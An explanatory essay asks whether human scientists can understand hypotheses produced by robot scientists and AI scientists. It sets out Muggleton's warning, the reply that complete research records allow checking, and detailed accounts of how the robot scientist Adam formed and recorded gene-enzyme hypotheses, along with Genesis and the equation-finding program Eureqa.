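# Can human scientists understand the hypotheses of robot scientists?

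## The warning, the reply and the remaining risk

A robot scientist combines artificial intelligence with laboratory robots to run the whole research cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it by experiment and interpreting the result. An AI scientist is a research system built on a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, and it may work only with code, data and published literature. Both can produce hypotheses that no person thought of first. This raises the questions of whether human scientists can understand such hypotheses and, if they can't, whether a full record of the machine's work would make up for that.

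In the late 1990s, Ross King, then at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, had the idea of automating research. King, Whelan and colleagues described the first such system in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). A robot scientist starts with background knowledge about an area of science, which is best written in the languages of logic and probability theory, according to an OECD account. It uses this knowledge to form a hypothesis, devises an experiment, runs it with laboratory robotics, interprets the result and updates the probability of each competing hypothesis. It then repeats the cycle.

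The 2004 system tried to find out what a yeast gene does by growing strains that lacked the gene on different nutrients. Its only feedback was whether the yeast died within 24 hours. According to Muggleton and Zauner in *Towards 2020 Science*, a report that Microsoft published in 2006, the system chose experiments that would separate rival hypotheses. If one hypothesis predicts that a strain will live on a certain nutrient and another predicts that it will die, the result after a day counts against one of them. This strategy was competitive with human performance, and it cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. Muggleton and Zauner presented the project as a demonstration of the entire cycle. King is more modest in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). He recalls that his group had automated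 each step separately but had not fully closed the loop, and that the first new discovery came in 2009 from the system's successor, Adam.

AI scientists came later. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a paper on their pitfalls, divides their work into four stages: generating a hypothesis, executing the experiment, writing the paper and reviewing it. Of the seven systems in its table, only The AI Scientist v1 covers all four stages, and five work in computer science, where an experiment usually means running a program. The 2004 robot scientist expressed its hypotheses in formal logic, whereas a language model writes in ordinary prose, often with a reasoning trace, the reasoning text it produces on the way to an answer. This difference matters for anyone who wants to understand the output.

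### Muggleton's case for machine-made hypotheses

Stephen Muggleton was one of King's co-authors in 2004 and headed the Computational Bioinformatics Laboratory at Imperial College London. On 23 March 2006 he published a two-page commentary in *Nature*, "Exceeding human limits" (listed in *Stephen Muggleton's Publications*). It drew on *Towards 2020 Science*, a report released the day before. Microsoft's announcement, *Computing to Accelerate New Era of Scientific Discovery* (2006), says that 34 scientists took part in the report. The work began with a three-day workshop in Venice in July 2005. Microsoft's *Towards 2020 Science* (2006) attributes each section only to its named writers, so the pages on "Artificial Scientists" give the views of Muggleton and Klaus-Peter Zauner, a computer scientist at Southampton.

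Muggleton and Zauner started from the claim that people could no longer form and test hypotheses in biology without computers. The main problem, they wrote, was that "scientists are not able to conceptualise the breadth and depth of the relationships" in the data, rather than the quantity of data. The commentary, as Entelligence's *automated scientific discovery holy* (2007) quotes it, extends the claim from biology to "many sciences" and gives scale and conceptual difficulty as joint reasons.

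Yeast, for example, has about 6,000 genes, which is a manageable list. But those genes form about 18 million pairs and about 36 billion triples, and the genes in any of these might interact. A biologist can think hard about any one pair, but nobody can hold the whole set in mind and see which parts of it belong together. *The Economist* similarly summarised Muggleton that week as arguing that people can no longer be expected to spot the patterns or grasp how one large database relates to another (reproduced in Nanopolitan's *New way of doing science?*, 2006).

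So machines would have to help form hypotheses. Muggleton had a particular kind of machine in mind. His commentary mentions neural networks and genetic algorithms, then turns to more advanced methods that extract hypotheses as logical rules. His own field, inductive logic programming (ILP), does this. An ILP program receives examples *E* and background knowledge *B*, and searches for a hypothesis *H* such that *B* and *H* together logically imply *E*. The result is a set of rules that a person can read. Muggleton and Zauner accordingly expected science to make growing use of systems that produce "human-comprehensible hypotheses". They were asking for a certain sort of automation, and certainly not opposing it. Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2021), in *Human-machine Scientific Discovery*, drew the same contrast fifteen years later: most AI approaches yield knowledge that people cannot comprehend, and logic-based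 learning is the proposed remedy. (Muggleton himself went on to test with experiments whether people do understand such rules.)

People can understand a hypothesis even if they cannot conceptualise the relationships in the data behind it, because reading a hypothesis is a different task from searching for one. A machine may have to go through millions of gene pairs to find the one that matters, and the finding may still fit in a sentence. This works as long as the best hypothesis is short, which Muggleton's premise does not guarantee.

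### Following, checking and explaining

"Understanding a hypothesis" can mean at least three things, and the arguments about robot scientists get muddled when they run together.

Suppose a houseplant keeps losing its leaves, and an app that has logged the household's habits for a year offers the rule that the plant drops leaves whenever it stands next to the fruit bowl. The owner *follows* this hypothesis if she knows what it claims and what it predicts, which is that the leaves will fall beside the bowl and stay on elsewhere. She *checks* it by finding out whether the evidence supports it. She might search the log for weeks when the plant stood by the bowl and kept its leaves, move the plant back and forth, or try a second plant. She can *explain* the result once she knows why it holds in terms of things she already understands, in this case that ripening fruit gives off ethylene, a gas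 that makes many plants shed leaves.

She could check the rule thoroughly without ever hearing of ethylene. She could also have a satisfying explanation for a false rule, if the real cause was a draught from the kitchen window. People usually need to follow a hypothesis before they can check it, since it is hard to test a claim without knowing what it predicts. But if a machine gives only predictions and no stated rule, people can still check its reliability by scoring each prediction, even though they have no hypothesis to follow.

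Explaining is the hardest of the three to define. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) uses a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this view, a phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. The plant's owner meets this criterion when she realises, unprompted, that she should keep the cut flowers away from the bananas too.

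### The warning

Suppose a machine searches for whatever hypothesis best predicts the data, with no restriction on its form. If the data are too complex for people to conceptualise, that hypothesis may well be too. Scientists would adopt it anyway because it predicts, but they would not know why it works. If science aims at understanding as well as prediction, automation would then have advanced prediction while setting back understanding.

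That argument depends on three premises: humans will sometimes be unable to understand machine-made hypotheses, scientists will use them anyway, and understanding has a value that good predictions do not replace.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) supports the first premise by pointing to chess, where no human can match the best engines. The comparison gives only partial support, because people who cannot play like an engine may still be able to learn why a given move was good. Closer evidence comes from Krenn's own field, quantum physics, where his programs design experiments that no human physicist had found. Krenn and Champion report that it usually takes weeks to understand the physics behind a design, which is slow but far from impossible. Krenn's group then built a program called Theseus, which represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes whatever a solution does not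 need. Its solutions can usually be understood at once. How hard a hypothesis is to understand therefore depends partly on how it is represented, which engineers can choose.

The third premise has the most support, at least for basic science. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They argue that it would transform technology, but that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its answers. *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024) likewise holds that in basic science the value of human understanding may outweigh the predictive power of an AI scientist. Part of this value is practical. *The Industrialization of Research* points out that a theory people can interpret lets them spot errors, form new hypotheses by analogy, connect findings across disciplines and know when the theory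 will fail. An engineer who needs a better battery has less reason to insist on understanding, so the warning is weaker in such cases.

The warning is mainly about explaining hypotheses, though in its stronger form it also concerns following them. *The Industrialization of Research* distinguishes the familiar problem that AI models are hard to interpret from a newer one, that the theories they generate may become inaccessible. In the first case, a scientist can read the hypothesis but cannot see how the model reached it. In the second, she cannot understand the hypothesis either.

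### The reply

One answer is that machines, unlike people, can write everything down. If a robot scientist stores every step of its reasoning, trained researchers can go through the record and judge the result, even if none of them could have found it. As an argument this has four premises:

1. The research record, meaning everything the system stores about its hypotheses, choices, procedures, measurements and conclusions, is complete.
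2. The record is true to the way the system actually reached its hypothesis.
3. Enough trained people are able and willing to read it.
4. Reading it exposes the errors that matter.

The builders of robot scientists have argued for the first premise from early on. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011), in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, called comprehensive records a natural by-product of the way robot scientists work, since everything they do can be made explicit. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) says the records cover what the machines have done "and why". An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes people, by contrast, as reluctant to record every detail, because it takes time, and as prone to errors and bias when they do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar claim for AI scientists,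 saying they can "preserve complete provenance", the full history of where each result came from.

King and his colleagues concluded from this that other scientists could repeat and reuse the work more easily. That conclusion is too narrow to support the reply, because a laboratory can repeat a procedure exactly and reproduce its mistake.

The second premise is much more likely to hold for some systems than for others. When a program derives a hypothesis by explicit logical steps, a log of those steps records its reasoning. A language model's reasoning trace is more text from the same model, and in any given case it may or may not describe the process that produced the answer. Researchers call the accuracy of that description the trace's faithfulness.

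The third premise is about people. *Automating the Practice of Science* accepts that scientists will have to learn to evaluate automated systems, as they already must with statistical software, and suggests that journals could require human authors to supply a critical evaluation with every machine-generated article. It also cites the "paradox of automation": the more efficient the system, the more the rare human contributions matter. But as the need for skilled evaluators grows, there may be fewer of them. *auto-psych* (2026), which presents a system whose agents propose and test theories of human cognition, warns that automation takes away the work that young scientists train on, and that the volume of machine-made papers could overwhelm peer review.

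The fourth premise drew an objection almost at once. World of Weird Things' post on the 2011 paper, *that's not what we meant by computer scientist* (2011), argued that machines would take bad published studies at face value, and that the resulting mistakes would be very hard to detect in gigabytes or terabytes of records. The blogger offered no test of this, and search tools have improved considerably since 2011. Still, the objection points to a problem that arguments for complete records tend to overlook, which is that completeness makes a record longer and therefore harder to read. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that readers must take an active part and meet some "cognitive friction", meaning that approving a result has to take some thought.

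If all four premises hold, the reply shows that humans can check robot scientists' hypotheses, which answers the fear that science would fill up with undetected errors. But it doesn't show that humans can explain why those hypotheses are true. The plant's owner may have a flawless log of every leaf and every banana and still have no idea why the rule holds.

### The remaining risk

A hypothesis can be followed, checked or explained only after a person or machine has proposed it. The last argument is about hypotheses that are never proposed.

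Every system has a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses it can express and consider. A logic-based robot scientist cannot propose a hypothesis that requires terms missing from its vocabulary. A language model can express almost anything, but it assigns some ideas such low probability that in practice it never produces them. A good research record shows which hypotheses the system tried and rejected, which most published papers do not, but it does not list the ones outside the system's reach. If scientists come to rely on the machines for hypotheses, those ideas will go untested, and even a careful reading of the record will not reveal them.

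*auto-psych* warns that scientists who consider only the theories from one set of agents might overlook good alternatives that those agents are unlikely to propose. King, an optimist about automated science, accepts part of the premise. He thinks present systems generate ideas in constrained spaces, often better than people do, but lack the big picture. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* leaves it to further research to determine whether AI scientists systematically favour certain kinds of ideas.

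Machines could also broaden science. Muggleton argued for them on the grounds that they would find relationships people miss, and human science has its own gaps and fashions. Machines with a limited hypothesis space narrow science only if people stop working outside that space, either because the machine's ideas are cheaper to pursue or because fewer people are trained to pursue others. The loss of explanation matters here too, because scientists who can explain a theory can reason by analogy from it to ideas the machine never proposed.

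## How the robot scientist Adam formed a hypothesis and recorded it

The reply to Muggleton's warning depends on a research record that is complete and accurately reflects the machine's reasoning. Both conditions are easiest to believe of Adam, the robot scientist that Ross King's group put into service at the end of 2005. Adam's software worked in explicit steps, which the group published along with the data. The group also tested some of Adam's conclusions by hand.

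Adam would fill a small office cubicle. With robot arms, it took yeast strains from a freezer, grew them in different nutrient solutions and carried them to a plate reader at intervals. It could start about 1,000 such experiments a day, each lasting several days, although King admits in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that the hardware and software often broke down and needed a technician. Adam measured only how much light passed through each culture, which falls as the yeast multiplies. It drew all its conclusions about genes from the resulting growth curves and the knowledge people had programmed into it.

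### The model of yeast

A yeast cell turns nutrients into the compounds it needs through a long series of chemical reactions. An enzyme, a kind of protein, drives each reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making that enzyme. King's group wrote down what biologists knew about some 1,200 genes and 800 compounds in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements. For instance, one of these statements links the gene ARO3 to the enzyme it encodes, and related statements list the compounds that enzyme consumes and produces.

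*Representation of research hypotheses* (Soldatova and Rzhetsky, 2011) describes the network these statements form as a graph in which the compounds are points and the enzymes are arrows between them. If the software finds a path from the nutrients in the dish to every compound the cell needs to survive, it predicts that the cell will grow. Deleting a gene removes an arrow, and if no other route exists, the software predicts that growth will suffer.

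Biologists believed that yeast had enzymes for certain reactions, but they had not found the genes that encoded them. King's group called these enzymes orphans. Adam's task was to find their "parental genes".

### Abduction

Adam filled these gaps by abduction, which means inferring a fact that, combined with existing knowledge, would explain an observation. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*. Suppose a biologist accepts the law that yeast needs sugar to thrive, and she finds a culture thriving in an unlabelled liquid. She infers by abduction that the liquid contains sugar. She could have reached the law itself by induction, perhaps after seeing ten cultures thrive in sugar solution and ten die in water. By deduction, she could use the law to predict, for example, that a culture without sugar will do badly.

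Of these, only deduction guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true. The law in the example is false because baker's yeast can also grow on ethanol, so the liquid might contain alcohol and no sugar.

King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, in *Automating Science*, write the logic of Adam's hypotheses as

*T* ∧ *H* ⊨ *O*

Here *T* is the theory (the model of yeast), *H* is the hypothesis and *O* is the growth they predict. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "logically implies". Inductive logic programming (ILP) uses a formula of the same shape but typically looks for general rules. An abduced *H* is instead a particular fact, such as that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. King and his co-authors think that most hypotheses in modern biology are of this kind.

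King's group first generated such facts by logic alone. They used Progol, Muggleton's ILP program, on one small part of yeast metabolism, the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. They gave it an incomplete model and a set of growth results, and it searched for the links between genes and enzymes that would complete the model, which biologists already knew.

This method was too inefficient for the whole of yeast metabolism, so for the orphan enzymes the group replaced it with a search based on evolution. The *Supporting Online Material* to their 2009 results sets out the steps, and the enzyme the group studied most closely illustrates them.

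### Three candidate genes for one enzyme

The enzyme is called 2-aminoadipate:2-oxoglutarate aminotransferase, or 2A2OA for short. Fungi need it to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s because of its role in antibiotic production and because a drug that blocked it might kill fungi. By the 1960s they knew that yeast had at least two versions of the enzyme, but they had not settled which genes encoded them.

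Adam's software first looked for orphan reactions whose loss, according to the model, should interfere with growth. It then searched its database for genes in other organisms that encode the enzyme 2A2OA, using the enzyme's number in the standard catalogue, 2.6.1.39. It found one, the brown rat gene Aadat, and compared this gene's protein with the proteins of yeast. Three yeast genes gave a good match: YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W, in order of similarity. (The names are addresses on the yeast chromosomes.) Adam therefore formed three hypotheses, each stating that one of these genes encodes 2A2OA.

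The assumption behind this search is that similar genes often descend from a common ancestor and keep its function. King's group still counted forming hypotheses this way as abduction. In the earlier work with Progol, a hypothesis had to account for growth results, whereas Adam's hypotheses accounted for the resemblance between a yeast gene and a rat gene. The growth experiments came afterwards, and they are a better test because Adam had not used their results to choose the hypotheses.

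### The growth experiment

Adam could only grow yeast, not observe which enzyme a gene encodes, so its software had to turn each hypothesis into a prediction about growth. If YER152C encodes 2A2OA, a strain without that gene should have more trouble making lysine. Lysine, or a compound close to it in the pathway, should then affect this strain differently from normal yeast. The software listed the compounds within two reactions of the enzyme and found that the laboratory had three of them: lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine.

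For each compound, Adam compared the strain missing the gene with normal yeast, growing each with and without the compound. Suppose lysine speeds up the growth of normal yeast by 2 per cent and of the altered strain by 10 per cent. The difference between those effects is the evidence for the hypothesis, since lysine might help any yeast a little.

The differences in growth were small, because biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. Adam therefore grew 24 copies of each of the four cultures on a plate with 96 wells. It arranged them in six Latin squares, grids in which each kind of culture appears once in every row and column, so that a warm edge of the plate could not favour one kind over another. King's group considered such a layout impractical to fill by hand.

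The software then fitted a smooth curve to each culture's readings and extracted features such as the maximum growth rate. It used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to see whether these features could distinguish the effect of the compound on the altered strain from its effect on normal yeast. To find out how easily chance could produce the same accuracy, it shuffled the labels on the cultures and tried again many times. These were the results for the three genes:

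| Gene | Similarity to the rat gene | Best accuracy | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YER152C | Highest | 74% | 0.033 |
| YJL060W | Second | 73% | 0.008 |
| YGL202W | Third | 80% | Below 0.0001 |

All three passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Sequence similarity to the rat gene had put them on the list, but among these three, the more similar a gene was, the weaker its growth evidence.

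In their own experiments, the group also purified the proteins encoded by the three genes and found that each one catalysed the 2A2OA reaction in a test tube. They then built strains that lacked two of the genes at once, because if several genes encode the same enzyme, one can make up for the loss of another. Yeast without both YGL202W and YJL060W died. Removing both YGL202W and YER152C had a larger effect than removing either alone, but removing YER152C from yeast that already lacked YJL060W made little further difference. They concluded that YGL202W and YJL060W encode 2A2OA and that YER152C "probably" does too.

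### Twenty hypotheses

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and 18 passed the 0.05 threshold. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance.

King's group then searched the literature and found good evidence that six of the 20 hypotheses were already established. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The six hypotheses gave the group an unplanned check on the method. Five had passed the growth test, and the sixth was correct but had only weak support from the growth data. YGL202W was one of the five, so 2A2OA was not strictly an orphan. Of the 13 other hypotheses that passed, one was probably a mistake, which leaves the 12 new findings that the group announced. The one remaining hypothesis failed the growth test and had no support in the literature.

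The direct evidence for the 12 is limited. The group tested three proteins in the test tube, but YGL202W was already in the literature, so only two of the tests concern new findings. Two years after the results came out, King wrote in Scientific American that nobody had reported a mistake but that, as far as he knew, no one outside his group had tried to reproduce the results.

Adam was probably wrong about the gene BCY1, which it hypothesised encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. The evidence looked excellent, because the model predicted that 11 compounds would affect a strain without the gene differently from normal yeast, and all 11 did. But biologists had good evidence that BCY1 encodes part of a protein kinase, a protein that controls other enzymes. Removing the gene might disrupt that control enough to change the yeast's growth in all these ways. Adam's model did not include control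 mechanisms, so its software could not generate this explanation. King's group found the problem by reading other researchers' papers, but left open the possibility that the gene has both functions.

Gower and colleagues see the simplicity of Adam's model as one reason for its success. The builders left out many facts and relations they could have included, which kept the reasoning manageable and limited Adam to hypotheses it could test. A drawback of that choice is that the model lacks control mechanisms.

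According to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir analysed Adam's hypotheses to find out why decades of research had missed these genes. They found that 14 of the 20 genes have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome. When a biologist deletes one gene of such a pair, the other often keeps the cell going, so the deletion seems to have little effect. In the previous section's terms, Adam had helped to check the hypotheses, but the explanation came from people.

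### Choosing the next experiment

A robot scientist with a limited budget has to choose among many possible experiments. To guide that choice, King's group gave each hypothesis a probability of being true and each experiment a cost, which was the price of the chemicals. King notes that some philosophers, including Karl Popper, deny that hypotheses can have probabilities. He answers that most working scientists tacitly treat some hypotheses as more likely than others.

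Suppose there are four hypotheses, all equally likely, and exactly one is true. One experiment costs 10 and splits them evenly: two predict that the yeast will grow, and two predict that it won't. Another costs 4 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. The information an experiment is expected to give, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the yeast grows. The even split gives 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no result can give. The uneven split gives 0.81 bits. But the first experiment yields 0.1 bits per unit of cost and the second yields 0.2, so the cheaper experiment is about twice as good value.

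Information per unit of cost looks only one experiment ahead. The rule that the group used in the 2004 system and later in Adam considers the whole series. Soldatova and Rzhetsky state it as minimising the expected cost of eliminating all but one hypothesis. For a set of hypotheses *S*, this can be written as

*EC*(*S*) = the minimum over experiments *t* of [*C*(*t*) + *p*(*t*) × *EC*(*S*⁺) + (1 − *p*(*t*)) × *EC*(*S*⁻)]

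*C*(*t*) is the cost of the experiment and *p*(*t*) is the probability that the yeast grows. *S*⁺ is the set of hypotheses that remain if the yeast grows, and *S*⁻ is the set that remain if it doesn't. When only one hypothesis is left, the expected cost is zero.

In the example, suppose the laboratory can run a cheap experiment, costing 4, that separates any one hypothesis from the rest, and an expensive one, costing 10, that splits any group of hypotheses in half. Two expensive experiments always identify the correct hypothesis, at a total cost of 20. With cheap experiments, the laboratory always runs one, needs a second with probability 3/4, and needs a third with probability 1/2. The expected cost is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the maximum is 12.

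Always choosing the cheapest experiment would have worked here too, but it fails when a cheap experiment can't distinguish between the hypotheses. If a nutrient costs 1 but all four hypotheses predict that the yeast will grow on it, the experiment gives no information, yet a cheapest-first strategy would still include it. Such waste helps explain the threefold saving over cheapest-first that Muggleton and Zauner reported for the 2004 system. Adam later repeated the 2004 experiments with slightly better results.

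Finding the true minimum means considering every possible series of experiments, and their number grows so fast that no known method can solve large cases exactly. Both systems therefore used approximations. King adds that one well-chosen experiment can provide evidence about many hypotheses at once, while people tend to consider one hypothesis at a time.

The rule also assumes that only one of the competing hypotheses is true, which would have been a bad assumption for 2A2OA, where all three seem to be true. In the orphan enzyme study, Adam instead tested each hypothesis against its negation, that the gene does not encode the enzyme, and chose compounds by their closeness to the enzyme and their availability. Adam therefore used the mathematical rule mainly to rediscover known gene functions, and made its new findings with a simpler procedure.

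### What the research record contains

King's group wanted a record that other programs could search and reason with, so they needed a fixed vocabulary. They used an ontology, which in computing is a set of defined categories and the relations that can hold between them. In 2006, Larisa Soldatova and King published EXPO, an ontology for scientific experiments in general. That year they also published work with two colleagues on an ontology for robot scientists. The version they used for Adam, LABORS, has categories such as hypothesis, trial, plate layout and expected result.

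The record is a tree ten levels deep, with 9,312 units by the 2011 count. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* follows one branch from top to bottom. The branch starts with the investigation into whether science can be automated and runs through the studies of orphan enzymes, 2A2OA and YER152C. Below these are the trial of lysine, the test within it in which Adam added lysine, and a single copy of the culture used in that test. This one culture has 298 light readings from the experiment and 51 from the growth stage before it. The whole project produced more than 6.6 million readings.

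According to the web page for the *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, the files are plain text and will open in any text editor. But they take up 366 megabytes, roughly 120,000 printed pages, and King's group designed them for analysis by computer. A researcher would normally query them, for example to find every test that involved the strain without YER152C.

A routine instruction that King and colleagues quote, "incubate with shaking overnight at 30 C", shows the advantage of a robot's records over a human's notebook. The instruction doesn't specify whether the shaker should turn 200 or 600 times a minute, whether it should move in circles or back and forth, or whether "overnight" means eight hours or twelve. A technician settles these details without thinking and may never write them down, but a robot cannot start until somebody has entered them. King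 and his co-authors argue that, because the values are already in the program, a robot scientist can record everything needed to reproduce an experiment "at almost no additional cost".

Detailed records also help with a problem that Gower and colleagues raise, which is that scientists assume experiments with the same settings differ only by random variation. This assumption is false if the room was warmer during one of the experiments, but nobody can know that unless the temperature was recorded.

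Each extra entry takes few extra resources once the system exists, but the system must first be built, and *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* acknowledges that its approach needs more resources than using no formal language. Adam also did not record everything. The same paper explains that a robot scientist could store every movement of its arms, but that it is better to keep only essential information in a structured form. People decided what was essential. They could not inspect the code of the program that controlled Adam's machinery, because a commercial supplier had written it and kept it private.

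King's group showed that seemingly useless entries in the record can turn out to matter. Before each experiment, Adam grew its yeast in a rich medium, just to have enough to start with. The group had not used the growth readings from this step to reach any conclusion about orphan enzymes. They later went back to them and found that yeast strains missing one of the 20 genes grew faster, on average, than normal yeast. This was a surprise because biologists often assume that evolution has already made normal yeast grow as fast as it can. The finding is a good argument for keeping such data, although the people who reused the record had also designed it.

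### Reasons and actions

A list of everything a machine did would not be enough for someone who wants to judge its conclusions. They would also need to know why it did those things. Adam's record contains both kinds of entry:

| Entry | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Research hypothesis | YER152C encodes enzyme 2.6.1.39 | Reason: the claim under test |
| Expected result | Lysine will affect the strain without YER152C differently from normal yeast | Reason: why this experiment bears on the claim |
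| Place in the tree | This culture belongs to the test of lysine | Reason: what the measurement was for |
| Plate layout | Which strain went into which well | Action |
| Light reading | The value, with the time and temperature | Action and its result |

The reason for proposing YER152C in the first place is recorded less directly. A reader has to combine the search procedure, which King's group published in separate files, with the database, which they froze in October 2006, to see that the search went from an enzyme number to a rat gene to a yeast gene. The search used ordinary computing steps, so anyone with the same programs and database could repeat it and should get the same three genes. This makes Adam a strong case for the reply, since its builders could store the derivation itself and nobody has to trust a description that the machine wrote afterwards.

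Adam's statistical conclusion is harder to follow. Adam used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and a person gains little from reading hundreds of trees. King's group therefore checked the results with classical statistical methods, which let them find out whether the forest could be trusted here without following every step.

Some reasons are missing from the tree because people, rather than Adam, made the decisions. They chose yeast, decided to concentrate on orphan enzymes and set the limit of two reactions. According to the supplement, the group focused on orphan enzymes because new knowledge was most likely to be found there.

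### Why these hypotheses are easy to follow

In the database, Adam's hypothesis about YER152C is a single line:

encodes(yer152c, ec.2.6.1.39)

Adam also stored the opposite claim, *not_encodes*, and could store an English version for people. Biologists made statements of this form long before robot scientists existed. Anyone who knows what a gene and an enzyme are can understand the hypothesis, and the prediction about growth comes from the model. Experiments are needed to find out whether people understand more complicated logical rules.

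The English versions contain some mistakes. In Soldatova and Rzhetsky's example, lysine has the code C00449, while the record lists it as C00047. King's article in Scientific American calls one of the three genes YJL202w instead of YGL202W, and gives the number of hypotheses that Adam confirmed as 20. A human reader can usually recover from such slips, but they are a reason to check the logical form when the details matter.

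Adam's hypotheses are easy to follow largely because King's group allowed only one kind, which linked a gene to an enzyme. The group accepted that the knowledge Adam produced was modest, though not trivial. Adam's search was large, but each hypothesis was simple, so Adam is little evidence about Muggleton's harder case, in which the best hypothesis is itself too complex for people to understand.

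### Genesis

King's group is now building a much more ambitious robot scientist, Genesis, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Gower and colleagues, who revised their account in February 2026, describe a system with 1,000 tiny bioreactors, which are computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast. Most biology laboratories have fewer than ten. The group is adding instruments that measure the compounds inside the yeast and the activity of its genes, so Genesis will have far more data than measurements of the light passing through a culture can provide. The group aims to produce the most detailed and accurate model of yeast, and to do the research a thousand times more efficiently than people could.

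For this they have developed a logical model called LGEM+. It uses five kinds of basic statement: that a compound is present in a certain part of the cell, that a gene is active, that a protein complex is available, that an enzyme is available, or that a reaction is taking place. A program called a theorem prover then derives conclusions from these statements.

Genesis's software thus returns to the purely logical abduction that had been too slow for Adam. Suppose the model predicts that yeast will die without a certain gene, but in the laboratory it lives. Some fact must be missing from the model. The program looks for a hypothesis *H* that, together with the theory *T*, implies the correct outcome *G*. It finds *H* by working backwards:

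*T* ∧ ¬*G* ⊢ ¬*H*

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊢ means that the program can derive what comes after it. Suppose the theory includes the rule that a cell with compound X can make everything it needs. If the program assumes that the cell cannot make everything it needs, it can derive that X is absent. Negating that conclusion gives the hypothesis that X is present, which would explain why the yeast survived.

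This often produces many candidates. Gower and colleagues keep the ones that an experiment might test, then pick out the plausible ones with flux balance analysis, a numerical method that estimates the rates of reactions in a cell. They prefer hypotheses that correct the error with the fewest new compounds.

Such a hypothesis can be as short as one of Adam's, and the theorem prover can supply a proof to store with it. But understanding a hypothesis also means knowing what it predicts, and that is likely to be harder for people with Genesis, because one added fact can open new paths through the whole network. Gower and colleagues warn that a small difference in an experiment's conditions may have a large effect on its outcome, and that rival hypotheses may need almost identical experiments. A biologist could understand the new fact and still need the computer to work out its implications.

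The group had not yet fully connected LGEM+ to the laboratory hardware, so this is still more a prospect than a result. They had tested how well it predicts which genes yeast cannot live without, and it got an F1 score of 0.266 out of 1. F1 combines how many of the genes it names are truly essential with how many of the essential genes it finds. This was the best result for a model of its kind, but well below the best quantitative models. The group suggests adding mechanisms such as gene regulation, which would make the model even larger. For now, a scientist who wants the most accurate prediction has to use a quantitative model, which can give a growth rate but no proof that a person could read.

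## Results that predict well and that nobody can explain

Eureqa, a program that Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt wrote at Cornell University and described in *Science* in 2009, is much less restricted than Adam, which could propose only one kind of hypothesis. Eureqa searches for an equation that describes a table of measurements. It runs no laboratory equipment, so it is not a robot scientist, but it has come closer than Adam to the situation Muggleton warned about, in which scientists use a hypothesis without knowing why it works.

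### How Eureqa searches for an equation

An older program, BACON, shows the basic idea. Patrick Langley developed it in the late 1970s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022). Suppose BACON receives each planet's distance from the sun, in units of the earth's distance, and the time it takes to orbit, in years. The figures are 1 and 1 for the earth, 1.52 and 1.88 for Mars, and 5.20 and 11.86 for Jupiter. BACON combines the two columns in different ways until it finds a result that is nearly the same for every planet. Time divided by distance doesn't work, because it gives 1, 1.24 and 2.28. The square of the time divided by the cube of the distance gives almost exactly 1 for all three planets, which is Kepler's third law.

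With a dozen variables there are far too many combinations to try in order, so Eureqa imitates evolution. Communications of the ACM describes a study of how yeast breaks down sugar, in which the researchers started the program with about 1,000 random but syntactically correct equations. Eureqa scored each equation against the data, kept those that did slightly better than the rest and combined their parts. One equation might contribute the square of a speed and another the cosine of an angle. Schmidt said in Slate's *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* (2011) that Eureqa repeats this billions of times, until it has exhausted "the space of short, simple equations".

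Eureqa also selects the data, giving priority to measurements for which the competing equations' predictions differ most. The 2004 robot scientist chose experiments in much the same way.

The preference for short equations prevents overfitting. An equation with more terms can always get closer to the data, and with enough terms it can pass through every point, including those that are wrong because of measurement error. Such an equation will predict new data badly. Lipson and Schmidt therefore made Eureqa balance accuracy against length, but no law of nature determines the right balance. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo, who used Eureqa in their own research, found that it sometimes returned an equation that was too complicated, or a completely different one after they changed the data slightly.

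### The pendulum and the bacterium

Lipson and Schmidt tested Eureqa on a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion looks erratic, but its total energy stays the same if friction is small. They recorded the motion with cameras and gave the program the coordinates. After a couple of days, it produced an equation for a quantity that did not change, which physicists could recognize as energy.

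For a single pendulum, the equation would be

½*ml*²*ω*² − *mgl* cos *θ* = constant

where *m* is the mass, *l* the length, *g* the strength of gravity, *θ* the angle and *ω* the speed at which the angle changes. A physicist recognises the first term as the energy of motion and the second as the energy of height. She can then tell, without calculating anything, that the pendulum will move fastest at the bottom. Eureqa's output has no such labels. Someone who had never heard of energy would learn only that a certain combination of speed and angle stays constant.

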